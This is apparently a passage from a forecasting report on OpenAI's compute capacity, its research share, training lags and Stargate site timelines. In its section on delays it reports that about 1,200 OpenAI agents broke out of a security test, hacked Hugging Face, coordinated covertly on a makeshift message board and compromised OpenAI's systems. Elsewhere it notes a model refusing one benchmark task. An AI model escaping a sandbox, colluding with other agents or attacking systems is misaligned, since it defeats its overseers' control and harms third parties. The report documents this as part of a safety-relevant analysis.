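The totals also probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them would add about 25%, and at most 50%. Leaving them out makes sense here because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out, a developer may not control such capacity and so can't move it to research. OpenAI also didn't pay for this capacity before 2026.

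### An estimate for 2026

Friar's figures stop at 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Spending offers a rough check:

1. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW (halfway between 0.6 and 1.9). That is $12.8 billion per gigawatt per year.
2. At the 2025 price, the $50 billion committed for 2026, a figure that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony, pays for an average of 3.9 GW.
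3. If capacity started the year at 1.9 GW, grew evenly and averaged 3.9 GW, it would end the year at about 5.9 GW.

Epoch AI also noted that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for all its capacity, it would end the year with only 4.1 GW. Much of that capacity is on older contracts, though, so it probably didn't, and 5.5 GW is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 4 to 6 GW. In November, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x per year, which is still consistent with the $50 billion.

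### The April 2026 memo and the 30 GW goal

In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors that it was "planning 30GW by 2030" and had already identified more than 8 GW, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A source told Kim that another 14 GW was in sight, which would leave about 8 GW to find. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that Anthropic was falling behind, so it had a reason to present its own capacity favorably.

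The memo also had a nearer forecast, and reports differ on its date. Quartz reported that OpenAI expected to be in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, which would mean by April 2027. But "within a year" is Quartz's paraphrase, and Epoch AI dates the forecast only to 2027. The end of 2027 is more plausible, because OpenAI's comparison figure for Anthropic, 7 to 8 GW, was for that date, and reaching even 10 GW by April would mean nearly doubling OpenAI's total capacity in the first four months of the year.

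To go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, capacity must grow by a factor of (30 ÷ 1.9)^(1/5) ≈ 1.74 a year. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the factor is 2.0. If the 30 GW is facility power and the 1.9 GW is IT power, the five-year rate falls to about 1.65. Any of these rates would be much slower than the tripling of 2024 and 2025.

| End of year | Steady growth to 30 GW | Growth through 12 GW in 2027 | Tripling every year |
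|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.3 GW | 4.8 GW | 5.7 GW |
| 2027 | 5.7 GW | 12 GW | 17 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 16 GW | 51 GW |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 22 GW | 154 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 30 GW | 462 GW |

Outside forecasts for 2026 match the tripling column, so any slowdown would begin in 2027. Starting from 5.5 GW, OpenAI would need to multiply its capacity by only 1.5 each year to reach its goal.

Even the slower, steady path would require OpenAI to add almost 13 GW in 2030 alone, more than twice the total it probably had at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for long. OpenAI already used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and its growth will eventually depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

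OpenAI has at least budgeted for the goal. At the 2025 price per gigawatt, the steady path would cost about $670 billion over five years, and the path through 12 GW about $910 billion. In a July presentation, OpenAI put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion through 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that the February figure of $600 billion was for compute alone, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. The 2025 price is unlikely to hold for five years. The same presentation projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash over the period, which investors would have to supply.

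### Why one forecast is only 2.2 GW

FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* estimates that OpenAI will have about 2.2 GW of operational capacity at the end of 2027, less than a fifth of the 12 GW in Epoch AI's example. That is only slightly more than OpenAI said it had two years earlier, which suggests that FutureSearch and OpenAI are counting different things.

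FutureSearch builds its forecast mainly from Stargate sites. It expects 1.2 GW at Abilene, 0.2 to 0.5 GW each at campuses such as Shackelford and Milam, 0.2 GW in the United Arab Emirates and 0.1 GW in Argentina. These total 1.9 to 2.5 GW, with a midpoint of 2.2 GW. FutureSearch says it is unclear whether capacity hosted by CoreWeave or Microsoft should count.

Putting that capacity back closes a little under half of the gap:

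1. The 2.2 GW is probably facility power, as the Abilene figure is. Dividing by 1.3 gives 1.7 GW of IT power.
2. If OpenAI had 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, about 0.8 GW of it was at Abilene and 4.7 GW was elsewhere.
3. Adding the 4.7 GW gives 6.4 GW at the end of 2027.

Either the remaining 5.6 GW is new cloud capacity that OpenAI starts using during 2027, or the memo's forecast is too high. FutureSearch is also too pessimistic about the campuses. It dates the announcement of five new American sites to May 2026, leaving builders only 19 months to finish them by the end of 2027. But OpenAI announced them in September 2025, which gives builders 27 months.

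### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI has disclosed how much power it uses but not how much goes to research. Estimates of the research share rely on leaked accounts and forecasts, with some inference to fill the gaps.

| Year | Research | Customers | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports and Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Leaked accounts, payments to Microsoft only |
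| 2026 | $32 billion | $18 billion | 64% | Leaked forecast; customer figure inferred |
| 2027 | $65 billion | About $30 billion | 69% | Leaked forecast; customer figure inferred |
| 2028 | $121 billion | $40–60 billion | 67–75% | Leaked forecast; customer figure inferred |

The 2025 figures are the best evidence because they come from audited accounts. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development, which Zitron thinks is mostly the cost of training models, and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers. OpenAI's total research and development expense of $19.18 billion overstates its spending on research compute because it includes salaries.

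Other evidence for 2025 gives a lower share. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, so serving customers cost about $8.8 billion of its $13.1 billion revenue. Adding the $10.59 billion for research to that cost makes research 55% of the total. This is probably close to the minimum, since it leaves out any research compute that OpenAI bought from companies other than Microsoft. Anthropic's split was similar that year, as Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, or 60% on research.

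The Decoder reports a forecast of $32 billion for training in 2026. Subtracting that from Brockman's $50 billion leaves $18 billion for customers. Digital Today, summarizing documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained, reports that inference takes more than half of revenue. Half of the $36 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 is also $18 billion.

The 2027 customer figure assumes revenue of $62 billion and a gross margin of 52%, the lowest OpenAI was forecasting. For 2028, Digital Today gives $121 billion for research compute. Digital Today and The Decoder both put that year's cash burn at $85 billion, so they are probably describing the same forecast.

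If so, OpenAI expected its research spending to level off after 2028. The forecast includes nearly $440 billion for training through 2030, and the first three years account for $218 billion of it. That leaves about $111 billion a year for 2029 and 2030, slightly less than in 2028.

None of the later figures separate experiments from final training runs. If final runs still take about a tenth of research spending, as in 2024, they would account for $3–4 billion of the $32 billion in 2026. MiniMax's share was similar, at 12%, when Epoch AI excluded its video models.

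### Why the forecast share may be too high

OpenAI made these forecasts early in 2026, and its sales have since outgrown them. Its annualized revenue was about $25 billion in February. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at about $70 billion by late November, more than OpenAI had expected to earn in all of 2027. If serving customers still costs half of revenue, OpenAI is now spending about $35 billion a year on it.

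If spending triples over a year and totals $50 billion, it ends the year at an annual rate of about $82 billion. If $35 billion of that goes to serving customers, research would get 57%. Serving costs may have fallen relative to revenue, which would raise research's share. At a 67% margin, the top of OpenAI's forecast range, that share would be 72%.

The July presentation leaves the share used for research uncertain. Its $856 billion total is $191 billion more than the $665 billion in the earlier forecast. Research would get 51% of the total through 2030 if all the extra money went to serving customers, and 74% if it all went to research.

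Research's share of spending may also overstate its share of gigawatts. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper hardware, so a dollar spent on customers may buy more power than a dollar spent on research. A reasonable central estimate for research's share of capacity at the end of 2026 is 60%, with a range of 50% to 70%.

### What research gets from a new gigawatt

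Research doesn't automatically get 60% of each new gigawatt. If the customers' share of the whole fleet rises at the same time, the new capacity has to cover that rise first. Suppose that OpenAI has 5.5 GW, with 3.3 GW for research and 2.2 GW for customers, and then adds 1 GW:

| Customer share afterwards | Customers | Research | Change for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unchanged) | 2.60 GW | 3.90 GW | +0.60 GW |
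| 45% | 2.93 GW | 3.58 GW | +0.28 GW |
| 48% | 3.12 GW | 3.38 GW | +0.08 GW |
| 50% | 3.25 GW | 3.25 GW | −0.05 GW |

If the customer share rises by eight percentage points, research gains 80 MW from the new gigawatt, less than the capacity of one building at Abilene. Research's gain equals its new share of the added gigawatt, minus the drop in its share multiplied by the capacity of the existing fleet. In the 45% row, that is 0.55 − (0.05 × 5.5) ≈ 0.28 GW.

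This effect is harder to see when capacity grows fast. If OpenAI went from 5.5 GW to 12 GW in 2027 and the customer share rose to 50%, research would still gain 2.7 GW. If it reached only 8 GW with the same split, research would gain 0.7 GW. A construction delay can therefore reduce research capacity by more than research's share of the missing capacity, if OpenAI gives customers priority.

OpenAI has reasons to move chips from research to products. In the April memo it called compute "a product constraint", and Friar wrote that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. However, OpenAI doesn't always meet a surge in demand by taking chips from research. The Decoder reports that when use of ChatGPT exceeded expectations in 2025, OpenAI bought extra capacity at short notice and paid more for it.

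### What would raise the research share

The strongest upward pressure on research's share of compute comes from OpenAI's own agents. The value of its researchers' coding-agent use, at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At October's rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million a year. Six more doublings would raise that to $38 billion, more than the whole training budget for 2026. List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run, but this growth must either slow soon or take compute from other uses.

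More efficient serving would also free compute for research. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could serve about 1.8 times as much. If customer demand had stayed constant, this improvement would have cut the 2.2 GW in the example to about 1.2 GW, freeing a gigawatt for research. But demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

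OpenAI could also free compute for research by serving users less. It shut down its Sora video model in 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* links the cuts to the cost of running AI at scale. Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription, so tighter limits on free use would free compute without much immediate loss of subscription revenue. A fall in demand would help research less, because Friar says that OpenAI commits money to new capacity in stages as demand appears. Research might then get a larger share of a smaller fleet.

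The chips on order lean toward inference. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) describes the company's Nvidia deal as "next generation inference compute", and Jalapeño is also an inference chip. This limits research only partly, because moving customers onto those chips would free other chips for training.

Better disclosure would replace much of this guesswork. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours of every workload and publish the split. In its made-up example, research that makes AI more capable takes 66% of a company's compute, or 20% if the company has agreed to slow down. The 66% is close to the leaked OpenAI forecasts, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI. A company can also choose to reduce this share, which matters now that OpenAI says it might slow development for safety reasons.

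### Research compute by year

The estimates below multiply total capacity by the research share. For 2027, the low total is based on steady growth toward 30 GW, the high total is 12 GW, and the central total is 8 GW, roughly the geometric mean of the two. OpenAI reportedly discussed in November whether to revise its 2027 expectations, which is a reason to doubt the high total.

| End of year | Total IT power | Research share | Research compute | Central estimate |
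|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 55–64% | 1.0–1.2 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 2026 | 4–6 GW | 50–70% | 2.0–4.2 GW | 3.3 GW |
| 2027 | 5.7–12 GW | 50–70% | 2.9–8.4 GW | 4.8 GW |

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's total compute to grow about fourfold during 2026, to nearly 7 million H100e. If research received 60% of that, it would have about 4 million H100e, up from about 1 million a year earlier. The range for 2027 is much less informative. Its low end is below the central estimate for 2026, so research compute measured in gigawatts might not grow in the last full year before the automated researcher is due.

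## Estimating the lag between new chips and new abilities

New chips take months to produce a better model, because OpenAI first has to train the model on them, but agents that already exist can use a new chip on the day it starts running. Some abilities come from better methods on old chips and don't need a delivery. The lag therefore depends on the use, and applying one figure to every gigawatt would misdate the effects of some by half a year or more.

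### From running chips to a usable model

A model trained from scratch on a new cluster goes through five steps:

1. Bringing up the cluster. Engineers install the chips and test them together. This took about three months at Abilene's first building, but Epoch AI's opening dates already allow for it, so adding it to the lag would count it twice.
2. The main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that such runs can take three months or more, and GPT-4.5's took between 90 and 165 days. A very long run isn't worth starting, because a rival could begin later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI used this trade-off in July 2025 to estimate that runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.
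3. Reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published a typical duration, but the GPT-6 Astra model gives a minimum. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by July 20, 2026, and Kahn reported on September 8 that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra days earlier. This step and testing therefore took at least six weeks, including a two-week pause.
4. Testing. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. A model for internal research can skip the launch but not the safety tests.
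5. Internal use. Chan and colleagues say that a company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately.

Three months for the main run and six weeks for reinforcement learning and testing add up to four and a half months, a rough minimum for a model trained from scratch. GPT-4.5's main run may have been long enough to bring the total to seven months.

OpenAI can also skip the main run. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, say that OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and the gains came from more reinforcement learning. A model made this way needs only the last three steps, so chips that arrive a few months before a deadline could still contribute.

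### GPT-5.5 at Abilene

The dates can be compared directly for one model, GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building was fully running on September 26, 2025. OpenAI announced 215 days (about seven months) later, on April 29, 2026, that it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at Abilene on Nvidia GB200 systems.

The first building's 127,000 H100e would have performed about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, assuming they ran at a third of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which it listed as the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI could therefore have finished a run of that size by the end of December, with four months left for reinforcement learning and testing.

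OpenAI didn't say when the training began or ended. Oracle started bringing racks into Abilene in June 2025, and if OpenAI used them as they arrived, the lag was about ten months. If training couldn't start until the second building opened around December 24, the lag was about four months.

It's also unclear how much of the training took place at Abilene. OpenAI may have done only the later stages there, as it could have with any model built on an older base. The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5 could be the foundation for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for the previous one. That makes a new main run more likely, but it isn't evidence that the whole run took place in Texas.

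Much of the research behind GPT-5.5 is older than the building; Brockman said the model capped a two-year research effort. Seven months is therefore how long OpenAI took to turn mostly existing methods into a finished model. The automated researcher may depend on methods OpenAI has yet to find, in which case a new campus could be ready before they are.

A second case would help a lot, and Astra is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's September post shows how its allocation of GPUs to Astra changed, but it doesn't include their locations.

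### Uses that start at once

New chips can be used to run agents with almost no lag. Once OpenAI has a model that can do research, every new chip can run more copies of it on the day the chip starts working.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so agents used at most 1% of research compute at the start of the year.

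The distinction matters most for capacity that arrives just before a target date. A Shackelford building that opens in February 2028 would come too late to train an automated researcher for March, but it could run one. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If that is even roughly right, OpenAI could run an automated researcher on the chips it already has, and the late buildings would only add copies.

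Experiments start on the first day too, but they take longer to produce new abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Researchers then have to build the improvement into a training run before anyone can use it, so the lag for experiments is the time needed to find an improvement plus the time for that training run.

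### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

If agents can make up for missing chips, a late campus matters much less. Researchers disagree about whether they can.

One side holds that experiments are the bottleneck, because an idea for improving a large model is worth little until someone has tested it, and the decisive tests need a lot of compute. On this view, a thousand extra agents would mostly lengthen the queue for the same chips. The other side argues that more labor can make better use of the chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully, testing ideas at small scale and dropping bad ones early.

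Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input increasingly limits progress. If σ is 0, the work needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers. They had 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is:

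ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Researchers working on bigger models may need bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute as the input with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its newest models. They calculated this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra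 experiments.

The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The same spending therefore looks like substitution in one version and dependence in the other.

Suppose labor and compute start with equal weight, and agents multiply OpenAI's research labor by ten with no new chips. Total research input rises to about 4.6 times its starting level if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

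#### How far to trust the two estimates

The weakest part of the study is its data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate roughly the reverse for OpenAI that year, with final training runs using only a tenth of the total.

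An error in the level of the ratio wouldn't change σ, because the constant absorbs it, but a change in the ratio over time would. The assumption is a bigger problem for the experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute is then on both sides of the equation, and the price ratio can explain only changes in headcount.

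The higher estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. At 0.89, compute and labor are weak complements, and the tenfold increase in labor would still raise research input about 2.9 times. Agents could therefore speed up research considerably even if chips limit it in the long run.

#### Replies and newer work

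*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) summarizes the wider debate. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that automating AI research probably won't speed up progress by itself, while Ho and Whitfill found problems with both the data and the models used to study the question. Whitfill and Wu have also become more cautious. They co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the pair's 2025 findings as inconclusive. As an easy way to learn more, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

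Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, also call the evidence mixed. They say the dispute depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers already make some predictions from very small experiments and may get better at it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments. The system being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed about 43% as much compute as the best human expert to reach a comparable score, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That figure covers seven of the benchmark's eight tasks because the model refused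 to do the other one. This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

For comparison, the central estimate for OpenAI's research compute grows from 3.3 GW to 4.8 GW during 2027, a factor of about 1.5. If the multiplier carried over to OpenAI's own research, better experiments could add more than a year of new data centers would. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, and experiments on one chip are much smaller than the large-scale tests that the other side considers the bottleneck. The final scores, regardless of the compute spent, also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

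In the other work of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. They estimate that research productivity would have to rise at least 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models rose 16 points, or about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop between better models and faster research isn't yet strong enough to sustain this but is getting stronger.

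*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found such an acceleration in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast AI systems become more efficient to run. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency gains accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49% doesn't help settle whether those are bottlenecks.

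To meet its target, OpenAI needs one sufficiently good system by March 2028, not a self-sustaining acceleration, and its supply of chips will grow in the meantime. The evidence supports treating agents as a partial replacement for new capacity, but not ignoring large campuses, partly because better algorithms seem to help most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in algorithms for the main training run has been worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. Some of what OpenAI's agents discover may therefore help only after a bigger cluster is running.

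### When an ability gets cheaper

An ability can also arrive before the chips a company planned for it, because the compute it needs keeps falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Chip supply grows much more slowly. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

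The intern target shows how large the effect could be:

1. In October 2025, Altman expected the intern to run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" by the following September. Take 500,000 as an example.
2. Over 11 months, a 13-fold yearly fall comes to 13^(11/12) ≈ 10.5.
3. If Altman's figure assumed October 2025 costs, the same work would need 500,000 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 48,000 chips by September 2026, about as many as one Abilene building holds.

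The true saving was probably smaller, because OpenAI may already have allowed for falling costs when it chose the figure, and research is harder than most benchmarks. Still, an outsider watching for 500,000 new chips as a sign that the intern was coming could have missed its arrival.

The 13-fold estimate measures how fast an ability gets cheaper after some model has it, but it doesn't measure when a model will first have it. The first automated researcher could be very expensive to run, and the price would fall only afterwards.

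The compute needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, by 3-fold to 10-fold a year according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At the slower rate, a run that would need 2.1 GW with the methods of early 2027 would need 0.7 GW a year later, the capacity Epoch AI expects Shackelford to have at the end of March 2028.

### Delays that new chips can't fix

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated through a makeshift message board. On July 20, after finding that agents had also compromised its own systems, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. As part of the same response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks.

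Some work stopped for longer. On August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold until safety checks were complete. If that run stopped on July 20, it had been on hold for four weeks by then.

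The August 7 restriction on Astra, which followed early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities, shows how compute can shift between models. Within a week, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their reinforcement learning GPUs, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. If these figures are right, Astra-class models had about a quarter of these GPUs beforehand, and the total fell by only about 2%.

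Total compute use would therefore have shown almost no sign that work on OpenAI's most advanced model had slowed. A pause can delay one system by weeks while research compute as a whole stays in use, so it counts toward the lag rather than the estimate of capacity.

More pauses are likely. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected progress to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, which could lengthen each run slightly even when nothing goes wrong.

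On November 30, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, with limits that rise as companies show that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

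Such a cap on perplexity would hold back the largest training runs, which most need a big new site, because the main training run is where a model's text prediction mostly improves. Reinforcement learning and agents could continue, and both can use new chips sooner. The proposals are not yet an agreement, so they don't justify a later date in the central estimate, but they are a reason to test a later date as an alternative.

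### The lag to use

The ranges below are measured from when the chips start running. The figures for a new main run come from the GPT-5.5 case, and those for reinforcement learning are a judgment based on Astra's six-week minimum and the usual delay for testing.

| Use of the new chips | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents on an existing model | None | None | A few weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing base model | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
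| New main run, then reinforcement learning and testing | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

When new chips are used for experiments, the lag is the time it takes to find a result worth using, plus the lag of whichever kind of training uses it. A safety pause like the one in summer 2026 would add two to four weeks to either kind of training.

Seven months is the safer assumption for the automated researcher, because a system meant to run whole projects may need a stronger base model than today's. Three months would be right if OpenAI can build the system by doing more reinforcement learning on an existing model, as it did with GPT-4o for more than one generation.

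## Placing each target on the delivery schedule

Subtracting the lag from each target date gives a cutoff, the last day on which new chips could start running and still contribute. The next step is to add up the capacity due by that day. The seven US Stargate campuses are the best measure because outsiders can check the dates for most of them. Together they come to 6,935 MW of IT power when complete.

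The comparison date for each target is the day when half of that capacity is running, plus the lag. A target within three months of that date counts as coming with its compute, an earlier one as coming before it, and a later one as coming after it. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold between 38% and 76% would give the same classifications, because several campuses have the same opening date.

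### The intern

OpenAI declared the intern goal met on September 6, 2026. With a seven-month lag, the chips had to be running by early February. By then, Abilene had two buildings open with 206 MW, or 3% of the planned total.

Even with no lag, the share is small. By September 10 Oracle had delivered six buildings, which draw about 0.9 GW of facility power, roughly a tenth of the 9.6 GW planned across the seven sites. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, the last model it has linked to a particular site, on older chips, when one or two of the buildings were open.

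The shares are about half as large when measured in compute, because the later campuses will get newer chips. Epoch AI's projections for the six campuses other than Lordstown add up to about 17.8 million H100e. Abilene had 255,000 H100e in February (1.4% of that total) and 764,000 in September (4.3%).

The intern therefore came well before the planned compute, but OpenAI wasn't short of chips. If its capacity grew evenly from 1.9 GW to 5.5 GW during 2026, it had about 2.3 GW in early February. Abilene supplied less than a tenth of that, and nearly all the rest was in other cloud data centers. Abilene did reach the "hundreds of thousands" of chips Altman had mentioned for running the intern, as its six buildings hold about 300,000.

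### The researcher

Seven months before the end of March 2028 is the end of August 2027. On Epoch AI's dates, three campuses will have something running by then:

- Abilene, complete, with 824 MW.
- Lordstown, with 214 MW, if it turns out to be a data center at all.
- The first building at Shackelford, with 140 MW.

That makes 1,178 MW, or 17% of the plan. Abilene accounts for 70% of that total, so most of the Stargate capacity that could train the researcher is already in place or nearly so. The total includes Shackelford because Epoch AI expects its first building to open on August 15, sixteen days before the cutoff. If "March 2028" means March 1, the cutoff moves to August 1 and that building opens too late to count.

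A lag of ten months lowers the share to 15%, and a lag of four months raises it to 21%. Neither changes the conclusion, because half the capacity won't be running until December 31, 2028, and a seven-month lag from then ends in July 2029, sixteen months after the target.

A second test is whether Stargate can supply a large enough training run in time. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, if the trend held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Abilene and Shackelford together will have 1.3 million at the end of August 2027. They pass 2.5 million on March 8, 2028, when Shackelford's fifth building opens, and a run that started then would produce a model around October. Shackelford alone won't reach 2.5 million until October 2028. So if the researcher needs a main training run of that size, Stargate can't supply it in time, and OpenAI would have to use another company's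 site or build on an older base model.

The company-wide position is much better. If OpenAI's capacity grows from 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 to 8 GW a year later, it would have about 7.2 GW at the end of August 2027, with a range of 5 to 10 GW. At a 60% share, research would get 4.3 GW, about three times what it had at the intern's cutoff, which is a large increase for a target that comes "before" its compute.

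### Three assumptions about the sites

Epoch AI's dates are the middle case. The other two cases use the same campuses and different opening dates.

The on-time case uses the dates that OpenAI, its builders and its utilities have given. Milam and Lordstown open by March 2027, as OpenAI said in September 2025 that they could. Doña Ana and Saline Township open at the end of 2027, and Oracle fills each Shackelford building in three months. This case is generous because it assumes the chips at Doña Ana start running the day construction ends. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave an earlier date of 2026 for New Mexico, but that date can no longer be met, since the June images showed no finished roofs.

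The late case adds a year to every Epoch AI date except those at Abilene, where all eight buildings had roofs by July.

| Assumption | Running on August 31, 2027 | Running on March 31, 2028 | Half running by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site on time | 2,315 MW (33%) | 5,613 MW (81%) | December 31, 2027 |
| As Epoch AI projects | 1,178 MW (17%) | 1,738 MW (25%) | December 31, 2028 |
| A further year late | 824 MW (12%) | 1,038 MW (15%) | December 31, 2029 |

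The on-time case is best treated as an upper limit, because Milam would have to open in full within four months, Saline Township was at the groundwork stage in March 2026, and Doña Ana has no gas.

The late case is harder to judge. FutureSearch says that 40–50% of the American data centers planned for 2026 face delays and that waiting times for transformers have reached five years in some markets. The late case puts the New Mexico campus at the end of 2029, which matches the longer of SemiAnalysis's two estimates, but on November 6 Epoch AI still listed the campus for 2028.

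Shackelford now looks safer than it did in the autumn. Texas resumed approving permits for data center gas plants in mid-November after a two-month pause, and on November 19 the campus's power supplier, VoltaGrid, received one for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. An earlier permit for 709 MW covered less than half of what the campus needs, though it would have been enough for the first three buildings. Shackelford therefore no longer faces the eight-month delay that a long freeze could have caused. Other sites could still be delayed, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during the campaign that she would pause all data center permits until the state had new guardrails.

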